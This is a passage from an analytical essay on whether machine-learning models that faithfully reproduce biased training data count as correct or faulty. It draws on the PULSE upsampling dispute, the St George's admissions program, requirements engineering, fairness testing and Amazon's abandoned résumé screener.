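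LeCun and Gebru never had the discussion he said he wanted. Gebru withdrew after LeCun posted a 17-tweet thread explaining bias to her and urging people to be less emotional. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), he later said that he admired her work and was sorry that the way he had communicated "became the story". She replied that it became the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". LeCun then left Twitter, asking people to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics.

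Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper, and its findings mostly support LeCun's diagnosis of this case. They varied the region that PULSE searched and restarted the search from many random points, but neither change seemed to matter. PULSE found a matching face somewhat less often for Black people (79.2% of the time) than for white people (83.4%), but they judged this difference too small to be the main cause. The most likely explanation was StyleGAN itself, because other researchers had found that 72.6% of the faces it generates are white. However, Menon and colleagues noted that generators of this type may exaggerate an imbalance in their data.

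Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, used pictures of cats and dogs to separate the effect of the training data from that of the method. They trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then used PULSE to sharpen blurry pictures of 500 dogs and 125 cats. It turned 101 of the cats into dogs and 10 of the dogs into cats. When they reversed the proportions in training and testing, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and one of 500 cats into a dog. These results with animals support LeCun's prediction that the same system, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

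But Jalal and colleagues tried a different method on the same data. It picks at random among the possible originals, favoring likelier ones, whereas PULSE settles on a single good match. When the training set was mostly dogs, the method turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats. Cats still had a much higher error rate (56% against 12% for dogs), but the two kinds of error were close in number, unlike with PULSE.

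A short calculation explains how a method can add to an imbalance. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and even the most catlike blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Then the probability that the animal is a dog is at least

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

so a program that aims to be right as often as possible will always draw a dog. It is as accurate as the blurry pictures allow, yet it produces 100% dogs from data with 80%. Accuracy and fidelity have come apart, and someone who says that a model is correct because it matches its data has to say which of them they mean.

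Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, ran an experiment closer to the one LeCun proposed. They trained PULSE and four other methods on a set of faces that was more than 80% white, and again on a set with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups. All the fairness scores improved with the balanced set, although it was also about four times larger, which may explain part of the gain. One method went from the worst score to among the best, while another scored fairly well with either set. PULSE remained strongly biased. When given blurs that contained no information about race, the version trained on the balanced set produced mostly Southeast Asian and Latino faces and no white ones.

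So LeCun was right that the data largely determine whom such a system favors, and Gebru was right that fixing the data isn't enough. LeCun's remedy of showing a network equal numbers of examples from each category suits a system that has seen too few Black faces. It would do little for St George's, because a training set with equal numbers of men and women would still contain the panel's penalties.

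### Correct but wrong to use

An easier view to defend is that a model can be correct and still be the wrong thing to act on. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, argues this about crime prediction in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If an event happened more often to one racial group, an accurate algorithm will predict it more often for that group. Adjusting the algorithm until the predictions look equal conceals the inequality without removing it, and can hurt the people the adjustment was meant to help. If crime rates really differ, for instance, a tool that ignores the difference will miss more crimes by Black people. Because most crime takes place within racial groups, the victims of those crimes will also disproportionately be people of color.

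Mayson would change what officials do with the score. A high score usually leads to detention, but it could instead lead to an offer of support. The score would be the same under either policy, and only the response would be more or less just.

Unlike Domingos, Mayson defends only predictions whose data fairly represent the event that matters. Where police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, arrests are a distorted record of crime, and Mayson says that officials should find a better target to predict or stop predicting.

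Xiang (2024), writing in *Daedalus*, argues that AI is not a perfect mirror, so changing a model's objectives or constraints can make its outputs more accurate as well as fairer. PULSE is a good example, since it reproduced the cats very inaccurately before anyone tried to correct it. Mayson's objection to distorting a model's predictions has force only when someone has checked that they were accurate to begin with.

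An organization can also address the worry that corrections hide the truth by keeping two models. St George's could have chosen applicants with a corrected model and kept the faithful one as evidence of the panel's prejudice. Researchers similarly use word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, to measure a society's stereotypes. Canceling the penalties would have hidden the prejudice only if the school had done it in secret.

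A good model can do harm even if its data are fair. In *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, written after the LeCun-Gebru exchange, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng imagines a system that sets interest rates for payday loans, built from unbiased data and without unfair discrimination at any stage. California lets lenders charge 459% interest on a 14-day loan of $100, and Black Americans use such loans disproportionately, so the system would still hurt them more than others. Ng objects to building and deploying the model for that business, even though the model has no error.

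A reader called Paf proposed a more extreme case in LWN's *Comments on "Bias and ethical issues in machine-learning models"* (2019), a discussion on a technology news site. In this case, a system learns only from criminal sentences in the American South between 1900 and 1950 and recommends a "reasonable" sentence to a judge. Paf expects most people to agree that, if the data included race, the system's sentences for Black defendants would not be reasonable. Its builders would presumably choose other data or remove the racial information, but Paf says they would then be altering the model to fit their own view of the world, which one might call their bias.

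Someone else in the discussion complained that the advice to builders amounted to making a machine's biases match society's. A third reader answered that the machine's biases should match the ones society claims to want, which may differ from those it has.

Paf is right that builders can't avoid a judgment here, but choosing the old sentences is also a judgment, so leaving the outputs alone isn't neutral. Domingos could say that these data are biased and that someone should replace them, but changing the outputs this way to remove a bias is a form of debiasing.

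The more modest view is that the sentencing model correctly describes what Southern judges did, but that a court would be wrong to follow it. This view puts the responsibility on the people who deploy the model. Yet a judge who asked for a reasonable sentence would instead have received an accurate estimate of the sentence Southern judges would have given.

The word "correct" also provides little assurance when it means only that a model matches its labels. Suppose a clerical error had swapped "admitted" and "rejected" throughout a college's records. A model trained on them would learn to turn away the strongest applicants, and the learning-theory guarantee would still hold. A defender can consistently say that the model is fine and the records are wrong. But the college would still have to fix the system before using it, just as it would if the fault in the records were prejudice.

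## The view that the model is faulty because it fails its requirements

Correcting the college's swapped records would count as repairing a fault, and critics of the faithful model want to treat prejudice in the records the same way. They hold that a program is correct when it does what people need, and that matching the training data matters only as a means to that end. Software engineers judge ordinary programs by this standard, and critics can apply the field's definitions and tests to learned programs.

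### Three senses of "correctness"

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which writes many of the standards that software engineers use, published a glossary of their terms in 1990. In it, IEEE (1990) gives three senses of "correctness":

1. the degree to which a system is free from faults in its specification, design and implementation;
2. the degree to which it meets its specified requirements;
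3. the degree to which it meets the needs and expectations of users, "whether specified or not".

A newer standard has replaced the glossary but keeps all three senses, according to the software company Squoring.

If the specified requirement at St George's was agreement with the panel, the program was very nearly correct in the second sense. It was not correct in the first sense, because that sense also covers faults in the specification, and copying a prejudiced panel was a bad requirement. The third sense depends on what the school needed. Franglen wanted consistency and presumably got it, since a program gives identical files identical scores. But the school also needed a lawful way to choose whom to interview, which the program did not provide. The same glossary entry can therefore be used to call the program either correct or faulty.

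Engineers check for these things separately. Easterbrook (2004) explains in *What are requirements?* that verification tests whether a program meets its specification, and whether the specification would deliver what people want if the developers' assumptions about the world are true. Validation tests whether the developers found the right requirements and understood the world properly. A later standard, IEEE (2012), covers both. Franglen was verifying his program when he compared its scores with the panel's. The senior committee that reviewed the program before the school adopted it had a chance to validate it, but saw nothing wrong.

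### How a program can meet its specification and still fail

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a scheme that explains this kind of failure. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) separates the machine, which is the computer with its new software, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will see and judge the machine's effects. Requirements concern the environment, and Zave writes that it is "the only thing" that matters for them.

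Jackson's main example is an elevator. The customer requires it to come to a floor when someone presses the button there. The software can't move the elevator directly, but it can switch the motor on and off and read the sensors in the shaft. A specification describes what the software must do, such as switching off the motor when the sensor at the right floor comes on. Whether the elevator then stops in the right place depends on how the equipment behaves. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it stops a quarter of an inch short.

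If S is the specification, K is what the developers assume about the world, and R is the requirement, the developers need to show that

S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from S and K without any further knowledge of the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course definitions taken from Zave and Jackson, explains that K describes the world as it is regardless of the machine, while R and S describe what people want. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* points out that developers can therefore negotiate or weaken a requirement, but not a fact.

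An air accident shows what happens when K is false. *Gathering Requirements*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides, analyzes Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off a wet runway in Warsaw. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, should be available whenever the plane was on the ground and at no other time. The software enabled it if sensors detected 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. This specification relied on the assumption that a plane on the ground would meet one of those conditions. In Warsaw the wheels failed to turn properly on the wet runway, and the software, working exactly as specified, blocked the pilot's attempt to use reverse thrust.

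The same slides cite a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council, which found that bugs in code account for only 3% of fatal software accidents. Most result from a poor understanding of requirements or from usability problems.

The St George's case fits the scheme well:

- **R:** The school chooses whom to interview on merit.
- **S:** The program's scores agree with the panel's gradings.
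- **K:** The panel's gradings track merit and ignore sex and origin.

If the program met its specification (S) and the assumption about the domain (K) were true, the program's scores would track merit, and the school's requirement (R) would be met. The program met S, but K was false, so R was not met.

On this analysis, the fault is a false belief about the panel, which made S look like a good specification. Jackson attributes such failures to requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system must achieve, rather than to programming. Defenders of the faithful model are therefore right that the fitting went well, but the admissions system was still faulty, as critics say. The school could repair the system by choosing a different S, or by reforming the panel and collecting new gradings that make K true.

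The scheme also explains why the historian and the admissions office can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same model. The historian requires an accurate description of the panel, which follows from S without any assumption that the panel was fair. Easterbrook gives the similar example of a door that opens when someone types a valid password. The same software may keep intruders out of an office but not out of a care home where residents share their passwords.

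Builders of learned models have less excuse than Franglen for overlooking K. The Carnegie Mellon slides warn students of unrealistic assumptions about machine learning and give "unbiased representative data" as one of two examples.

### Fairness bugs and how to find them

In software engineering, a bug is an imperfection in a program that makes its actual condition differ from the required one. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, extends this definition by calling any imperfection in a software system a fairness bug if it causes a mismatch between the actual and required fairness conditions. Fairness testing means running the software to reveal such mismatches.

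Under this definition, a model can match its data perfectly and still contain a bug, because the data don't determine what fairness requires. The definition doesn't either, so developers have to choose a fairness condition first. The survey lists seven common ones, some of which conflict with each other.

An engineer can test a calculator by entering 2 + 2 and checking that the answer is 4, but a fairness tester has to compare at least two outputs, since a single applicant's score can't reveal unequal treatment. One method is to change only a protected attribute, such as sex, and see whether the output changes. Collier did this at St George's, and the 18-point jump would count as a fairness bug. Another is to compare whole groups and report a bug if the gap between their results exceeds a threshold the developers chose beforehand.

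A more demanding version of the first method also changes whatever the protected attribute affects. Akash, Kumar and colleagues demonstrate it in *Fairness Invariants* (2026) on a toy hiring program that does not take ethnicity as an input. The program hires anyone from a college ranked fifth or better, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. In the simulated population, people from one ethnic group attend colleges ranked five places lower than they otherwise would. Someone outside that group with 11 years of experience and a degree from the 15th-ranked college is hired, because 11 − 15 = −4. The same person in the disadvantaged group would have gone to the 20th-ranked college, scored −9 and been rejected.

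Akash and colleagues generated 30,000 applicants and paired each with a copy of a different ethnicity. The decisions differed in 2,250 pairs, or 7.5%. They would have found no differences if they had changed only the ethnicity and not the college as well.

Whether the program has a fairness bug is debatable. Akash and colleagues describe such bugs as unequal outcomes for people with identical relevant qualifications, but the people in these pairs attended different colleges. Counting the pairs as unfair assumes that a five-place difference in college ranking has nothing to do with ability. This is reasonable if the disadvantaged group had worse access to good colleges and learned just as much elsewhere. An employer with evidence that graduates of better-ranked colleges do the job better could disagree, and the test can't show who is right.

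Once the tester has decided which pairs are unfair, the remaining work is ordinary debugging. The researchers' tool, Remi, learns short rules that describe where the unfair pairs occur. It can then refer similar new cases to a person or change the decision. Applying these rules reduced the toy program's unfair pairs from 2,250 to 2. In neural networks, where nobody can read the decision rule directly, it removed 40% to 70% of the discriminatory decisions.

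### Bias as a defect in quality

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, argue that bias is a quality defect as well as a moral problem. Established models of software quality include performance and consistency, and a biased classifier performs worse for some users than for others. For example, it may reject a larger share of creditworthy women than of creditworthy men. A developer who cared only about quality would still have a reason to fix the bias.

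Xiao and colleagues propose changing the recorded group of some people in the training data. Suppose a firm hired 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. If a developer relabels about 27 of the hired men as women, both groups will have a hiring rate of about 45%, and sex will no longer predict the outcome. Xiao and colleagues' full method includes a more elaborate version of this step for features that stand in for sex or race. They tested it on ten tasks with six kinds of model. On average, it raised disadvantaged groups' true positive rate, which is the share of people with a favorable label whom the model correctly identifies, by 17.5%. The method deliberately makes the training data less accurate, which would make no sense if a model's only job were to match its data.

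Xiao and colleagues' argument works best for models that predict worse for one group than for another. It is weaker for a model that copies unfair decisions equally well for every group, because the model's true positive rates, measured against those decisions, would be equal. They also measured the gap in favorable outcomes between groups, which doesn't depend on labels, but that gap could reflect a real difference in qualifications.

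*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with that last difficulty by matching people in the test data who belong to different groups but have similar features. Differences in qualifications are then less likely to explain any gap between the groups. However, matching doesn't correct prejudiced labels.

Few developers seem to run such tests. Openja, Khomh and colleagues examined the test code of 11 open-source projects in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023). They found that bias and fairness testing was most common in recommendation systems, at 6%, and computer vision, at 3.9%. Many of these projects don't make decisions about people, so the figures may understate how often developers of hiring or lending software test for fairness.

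### Sample requirements for a hiring screen

An employer could write testable requirements for a program that screens job applications. The thresholds below are examples, and a real employer would have to justify each one.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and ethnic origin have no direct effect | Score 2,000 applications twice, changing only names, pronouns and stated origin | The decision changes for at most 10 applications |
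| Origin has little indirect effect | Repeat the test, also changing details that depend on origin but not on ability to do the job | The decision changes for at most 40 applications |
| Qualified applicants have similar chances | Have independent assessors grade applications against written job criteria, then compare the pass rates of qualified applicants in each group | The gap is at most 5 percentage points |
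| The employer can explain large gaps in selection | Divide the lowest group's pass rate by the highest group's | The ratio is at least 0.8, or the employer gives a written justification before use |
| The assessors ignore sex and origin | Give different assessors the same application under different names | The average grades differ by at most 1 point in 100 |

The first four rows specify how the software must behave. The fifth tests an assumption about the world, namely that the assessors' grades are a fair reference. St George's needed a check like this on its panel.

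In the fourth row, if 30% of men and 21% of women pass the screen, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.7. The employer then has to find out whether the gap comes from a real difference in qualifications or a fault in the screen.

The test in the third row needs a large sample. Suppose the screen passes 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. If the employer tests it on 200 qualified people from each group, a gap of more than five points will appear by chance about one time in five. With 2,000 from each group, a gap that large would almost never appear. A small employer couldn't find that many qualified people and would have to rely more on the first two tests, which compare each application with an altered copy of itself.

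### Whether a bad specification is a malfunction

A defender of the faithful model can accept that St George's chose a bad specification and still deny that the program malfunctioned. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) provide the philosophical argument for this position in *On malfunctioning software*, where they distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An object dysfunctions if it does not do what it is supposed to do, or does it less reliably than others of its type. It misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable and harmful side effect, as when an oven damages the kitchen floor.

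One screwdriver can be worse than others of the same design, but every copy of a program contains the same instructions. If one copy goes wrong on sound hardware, they all will, so the mistake must be in the design. Floridi and colleagues imagine a program that should multiply two numbers but adds them because of a programmer's mistake. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7. They judge it as an adding program and conclude that it does not malfunction and that only the designer, who made the mistake, is responsible. In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2014) similarly argues that a programmer's error cannot make a computer in good physical order miscompute.

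A model trained on prejudiced gradings is a similar case. Its builders wanted a program that selects on merit but made one that predicts gradings. By this reasoning, the model predicts gradings well, and the builders made the mistake.

Few customers would accept that the adding program was working correctly. Floridi and colleagues describe such software as incorrectly designed, and under IEEE's first sense of correctness, faults in design and specification make a program less correct. Their argument is about what counts as a "malfunction" and who is to blame. Someone could accept it and still say that the admissions program was incorrect and that the school should have withdrawn it.

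They also allow that software can misfunction in one loose sense, if it has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it and a comparable program could do the same job without that effect. Their example is a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever the user performs a particular series of steps, when a rival word processor doesn't. By this test, a screening model misfunctions if it marks women down and another model could choose applicants just as well without doing so. Isley and colleagues' tests of rubric models suggest that such alternatives exist.

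This reply works only if the model's function is to choose applicants. If its function is to predict the panel's gradings, it must reproduce the penalties to predict them accurately. The disagreement is then about which function the model was meant to have.

Because the model is judged against the alternatives, the verdict can also change while the software stays the same. Floridi and colleagues think people may come to see pollution as a malfunction in cars once clean cars are widely available at a similar price. Similarly, a biased screening method might be regrettable while it is the best available, but faulty once a fairer method works equally well.

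de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the assumptions behind the argument. They say it treats a program as a self-contained unit through which engineers completely control a machine. Modern software is too complex for anyone to find every fault in it, and many people and other programs have a hand in creating and running it. It can therefore perform badly even if the hardware is sound and nobody made a design error. This reply seems particularly apt for learned models, whose builders do not choose the individual weights. It is less useful for St George's, because Franglen wrote the rules by hand and could have seen the penalties in them.

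### Whose requirements count

In Zave and Jackson's definition, a requirement expresses what the customer wants. If the assessors at St George's were the customer and had knowingly wanted fewer women and fewer applicants with non-European names, a program that penalized both groups would have met its requirements. It would therefore not count as faulty under the view that a faulty model is one that fails its requirements.

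One reply is that other people's needs count too. The Carnegie Mellon slides define stakeholders as everyone with an interest in a project or whom it may affect, including regulators. Under that definition, applicants would clearly be stakeholders in college admissions software, which the slides give students as an example. But stakeholders often want incompatible things, and identifying more of them doesn't settle whose needs should prevail.

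The law settles some of these conflicts. The Race Relations Act applied to St George's whatever its assessors wanted, so the school had no power to waive the requirement not to discriminate by race. Similar duties apply to newer systems. Peng and colleagues cite a joint statement in which US federal agencies call for innovation to comply with civil rights law.

The case for calling a model faulty because it breaks the law is stronger when the model makes the decisions itself. A car isn't defective because its driver speeds, and a defender could fairly say the same of a model that only advises people who are free to ignore it. But if a car chose its own speed and regularly broke the limit, its owner would take it back to the dealer. The St George's program was closer to this second car, because by 1982 it did all the initial selection. The historian uses the same model lawfully, so the legal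 argument doesn't show that every copy of it is faulty.

### Whether unstated requirements bind

Builders may also object that nobody told them the model had to be fair, but this objection is weak under IEEE's third sense of correctness, which covers needs that nobody specified. A trial version of a guide to software engineering (IEEE, 2001) likewise includes a definition of quality as the ability to satisfy "stated or implied needs". These definitions are not laws, but they show that engineers don't treat the written specification as the limit of their responsibility.

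A system's purpose can imply needs that nobody wrote down. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of technology between a system's effect function, which is what it does, and its purpose function, which is what people use it to achieve. One example is a system that classifies photographs of faces to detect criminals. Its effect function is classifying images, and it may do that as its builders intended. But the categories have no basis in established evidence about crime, so the classifications can't serve the purpose of detecting criminals.

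The effect function of the St George's program was to predict gradings, and its purpose function was to choose which applicants to interview for medical school. Anyone who knew the purpose could have worked out that a surname should not count 15 points against an applicant, even if nobody had written this down.

If every unstated requirement counted, a dissatisfied user could call any program faulty by inventing a requirement after the fact. A reasonable limit is to count an unstated requirement only if the law imposed it or the people who commissioned the system would have agreed to it if asked at the start. Fair treatment of women passes both tests if the school sincerely wanted to select on merit. A requirement to admit more students from poor families might pass neither, even if it were desirable.

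The second test can also apply to prejudices that no law forbids. Suppose the panel had favored applicants who played rugby, and the program had learned to do the same. A school that wanted the best future doctors would have had good reason to call this a fault. If the school said that it valued rugby players for their own sake, the critic would have to argue that it was wrong to do so.

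## The view that the model should be judged by fitness for purpose

A medical school can write down that a surname must not lower an applicant's score, but nobody can write a rule that picks out the applicants who will make good doctors. If someone could, a programmer could code it and the school wouldn't need examples. For this reason, some software engineers think that "correct" and "faulty" are the wrong words for a learned model, and that people should ask whether it is good enough for a particular use.

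### Kästner's case against "model bugs"

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building software with learned components, uses the example of a function that takes a date and returns the next one. Its specification requires the Gregorian calendar, so anyone can work out the right answer for any date. One wrong answer is a bug, and nobody would accept a version that was right 99% of the time. If the customer needs the Hebrew calendar, the function is still correct but useless to them. Checking the dates against the specification is verification, and finding out which calendar the customer needs is validation.

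The developers of a model that looks for cancer in medical scans can state the goal and collect examples, but they can't write a specification that gives the right answer for every scan. That is why they use machine learning. They expect some mistakes and won't reject the model for a single one. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts such models with tax software. A tax program that gets 2% of returns wrong needs fixing, but for some hard prediction problems developers would be happy with a model that gets 30% of answers right.

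Kästner then compares training to requirements engineering. A requirements engineer generalizes from interviews to a specification, and a learning algorithm generalizes from examples to a rule. On this comparison, the trained model is a specification derived from data. Standard tools generate the code that runs it, so little is left to verify. The remaining task is validation, which means finding out whether the rule suits the people who need it.

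This view is a helpful way to look at St George's. A committee that found the penalty for non-European names in a draft admissions policy would ask whether the school wanted such a rule, and nobody would defend the rule by saying that the computer applied it accurately. Most learned models are much harder to read than Franglen's rules, and Kästner admits that this makes them harder to validate than a written specification.

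Kästner recommends that developers talk about a model's fit or accuracy instead of its "correctness" or "model bugs". He quotes the statistician George Box: "All models are wrong, but some are useful." Newton's laws, for example, are wrong near the speed of light but work well at everyday speeds. The accuracy a model needs depends on its use and the alternatives. If one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is 99.95% accurate but detects no cases.

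To compare a model with such a baseline, Kästner calculates how many of the baseline's errors it removes:

reduction in error = (model accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

GRADE, the Texas admissions model, beat the baseline of rejecting everybody by 87.1% to 84.4%, so it removed about 17% of the baseline's errors.

The argument is convincing for isolated mistakes but less so for prejudice, because its mistakes fall on one group. Kästner does say developers should look at how mistakes are distributed as well as how often they occur.

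A model without a complete specification can still have a partial one. Kästner, Kang and Apel concede that developers can state some fairness requirements formally. "Changing only the applicant's sex must not change the score" is as definite as the rule for dates, and the scores for a single pair of files can violate it even if nobody knows what either score should be. It seems reasonable to call such a violation a bug.

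In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning, Kästner and colleagues take a position in between. They propose that developers list the behaviors they expect of a model, such as recognizing pedestrians in wheelchairs or being fair to people of different ages, and measure how often it fails at each. They call such a list a soft specification, because one failure doesn't make the model buggy. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) keeps the word "bug" but treats bugs as tolerable while their proportion stays within a set limit, and as something developers should fix by retraining the model on more data. Under either proposal, someone has to choose an acceptable failure rate, and a rate that is acceptable for blurred photographs may not be acceptable for sex discrimination.

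### Test data as the specification

Engineers who build safety-critical systems are less willing to do without specifications. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who work for the car-parts maker Denso, propose in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) that the test data should serve as the requirements specification. The developer and customer would agree at the start on what the test set must contain and how well the model must do on each part of it.

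Kuwajima and colleagues give the example of a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles. In their specification, 40% of the test scenes show fine weather by day, 30% fine weather at night, 20% rain by day and 10% rain at night. By day the model must recognize 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because city streets are full of people then. At night it must recognize 85% of each. They contrast this with the usual practice of splitting one dataset into a training set and a test set, where developers can only assume that the test resembles the conditions in which the model will work.

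The proposal gives "correct" a definite meaning again, but it relies heavily on the labels. People can usually check a pedestrian label by looking at the photograph. If a college uses its committee's past decisions as test labels, the committee's prejudices become part of the specification.

Suppose the test set has 500 men and 500 women, and the committee judged everyone properly except for 50 qualified women whom it rejected because of their sex. A model that judged every applicant properly would match the labels for all 500 men but only 450 women. That is 95% overall, so the model would just pass a requirement of 95% accuracy. Now suppose the college, hoping to protect women, requires 95% accuracy for each sex separately. The fair model scores 90% on women and fails, while a model that copies the committee scores 100% on both and passes. *The extra safeguard has made the specification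 worse for women.*

A held-out test of the same applicants would also mislead the college, but the college could treat the result as imperfect evidence. If the test set is instead the specification, the fair model is incorrect by definition.

Kuwajima and colleagues could reply that they want developers to build test sets deliberately, and a college could have independent assessors label the files. Kuwajima and colleagues also suggest that a label may be wrong if the model's answer disagrees with it but a visualization shows that the model relied on a sensible part of the image. These are good precautions, but they involve judging the test data against what the customer needs. So test data can serve as a specification only after someone has validated them.

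### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Even a test set with perfect labels may not distinguish between many different models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in a similar way, since 3 and 7 solve it as well as 4 and 6.

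Suppose two models each match an admissions record on 900 of 1,000 held-out files. If their mismatches fall on different files, the models give opposite answers for 200 applicants. One model's 100 mismatches might be spread across all kinds of applicants, while the other's might all be rejections of women. The models could also give the same answers on every held-out file but different answers for later applicants, like the two rules about low grades and foreign degrees that fit the same record.

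D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for this problem in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random steps in training. The models scored similarly on the usual held-out test. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use chosen inputs to check for a particular behavior. Some stress tests, such as fairness tests, compare results across groups or change one detail of an input. Others use data that differ from the training data in a known way. In every application, the models behaved differently from one another, and the differences affected fairness as well as reliability.

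This is a problem for anyone who says that a model is correct because it matches its data. Both models in the admissions example match the record equally well, so both would be correct by that standard, yet they treat 200 people in opposite ways. A developer who prefers one of them needs a reason from outside the record. D'Amour and colleagues also found that requiring the right behavior need not lower the held-out score, so a developer can sometimes get a fairer model without losing measured accuracy.

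Two models trained on the same data with the same code can differ because of the random seed alone, which weakens a common way of assigning blame for bad results. *A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (2026) recommends first testing a model on data from a system whose workings are fully known. If the model passes but then does badly on real data, the paper concludes that the data are the most likely cause. The bad result may instead come from an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, that nobody checked.

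Yang and colleagues studied whether finer tests can distinguish such models. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge whether Amazon reviews were favorable, changing only the random seed. All had similar accuracy on reviews like those in training. The researchers then checked whether scores on particular kinds of review, such as those containing "not" or "never", correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar data. They describe the results as preliminary but promising.

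Underspecification does not explain the bias at St George's, however. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a model must have the defect to get the best score. One skin-cancer model, for example, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse, but they would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had examined the patient. When the record is prejudiced, the best-scoring model must likewise reproduce the prejudice, whatever random seed is used to train it.

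### Validity as a test of fitness

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) uses concepts from the social sciences to make the vague phrase "fit for purpose" more precise. Under its criteria, an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must at least be valid, value-aligned and reliable. It is valid if it measures what its designer intends to measure, value-aligned if it complies with the values of the people it affects and the people who work with it, and reliable if its results are consistent over time and in different conditions.

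Several of the ways researchers check validity would have been useful at St George's. One is to compare a measure with another measure of the same thing. Franglen did this when he compared his scores with the panel's, but Coston and colleagues pass on a warning that the second measure may have the same limitations as the first. Another is to check that a score is unrelated to things it should be unrelated to. Collier's test showed that the program's scores failed this check for sex and race.

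A third method is to check whether the score predicts a related outcome. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare workers decide which reports of abuse to investigate, estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home. Researchers found that children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. They took this as evidence that the tool measured danger to the child and not just officials' habits. St George's could have compared its scores with students' later exam results, but it would have had no results for the applicants it rejected.

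Coston and colleagues argue that validity comes before fairness, because it is hard to assess whether a model is fair without knowing what it measures. This is often true when comparing groups, but less so for Collier's test, which revealed discrimination without establishing whether the scores measured merit.

Their definition doesn't settle whether Franglen's program was valid, because that depends on whether he intended to measure gradings or merit. But Coston and colleagues want that intention stated before anyone builds the model. They dislike checklists for confirming that a team has done everything necessary for release, because such lists presuppose a release. They would rather ask whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, since it may not be.

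A related criticism is that debates about the ethics of AI often skip the question of whether a product works. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) treats product failure as a risk in its own right. People can be harmed when they misunderstand what a system can do, and misleading advertising can encourage this misunderstanding. The report adds that some failures appear only in real use, so even informative tests beforehand may not be enough.

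### Amazon's résumé screener

Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that seems to have been both unfair and ineffective. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story that relied on five people familiar with the project, reported that a team had been working on the tool since 2014. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. According to The Week's *Amazon axes ‘sexist’ AI recruiting tool*, the aim was to put in 100 applications and get back the top five.

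By 2015 Amazon had realized that its hiring tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Goodman's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges. The usual explanation, which Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) repeats, is that Amazon trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

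That explanation is incomplete. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, and the company had hired 90 of the men and 10 of the women. Both groups would have a 10% success rate, so penalizing the word "women's" would not help a model predict who got hired. The penalty makes sense if the company had hired men at a higher rate, or if the tool rewarded résumés for resembling those in its training set. Goodman describes the second process and says it is virtually certain to reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce.

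The tool's near-random results got less attention than its bias. The summary in Arab News (2018), which reprinted the Reuters story under the same title, says that Amazon shut the project down with the technology "returning results almost at random". Recruiter instead says that Amazon abandoned the tool because of its bias against women. Both reasons may have mattered, but near-random results would have been reason enough for a company that wanted good engineers. If ten of 100 applicants are strong and a program picks five at random, there is a 58% chance that none of the five is strong.

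A hiring tool can be both useless for finding talent and discriminatory. A program that gave everyone a random rating and then took a star off any résumé containing "women's" would have both faults. Fixing one wouldn't fix the other. Without the penalty, the ratings would still be nearly random, and a tool that predicted past hiring decisions more accurately might have penalized women more consistently.

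This case is weak evidence of a model faithfully copying biased data, though people often cite it as an example. The news reports give no figures for how well the tool matched any record, and its near-random results suggest that it may have matched badly. The case is a much better example of a system that was unfit for use, however closely it matched its data.

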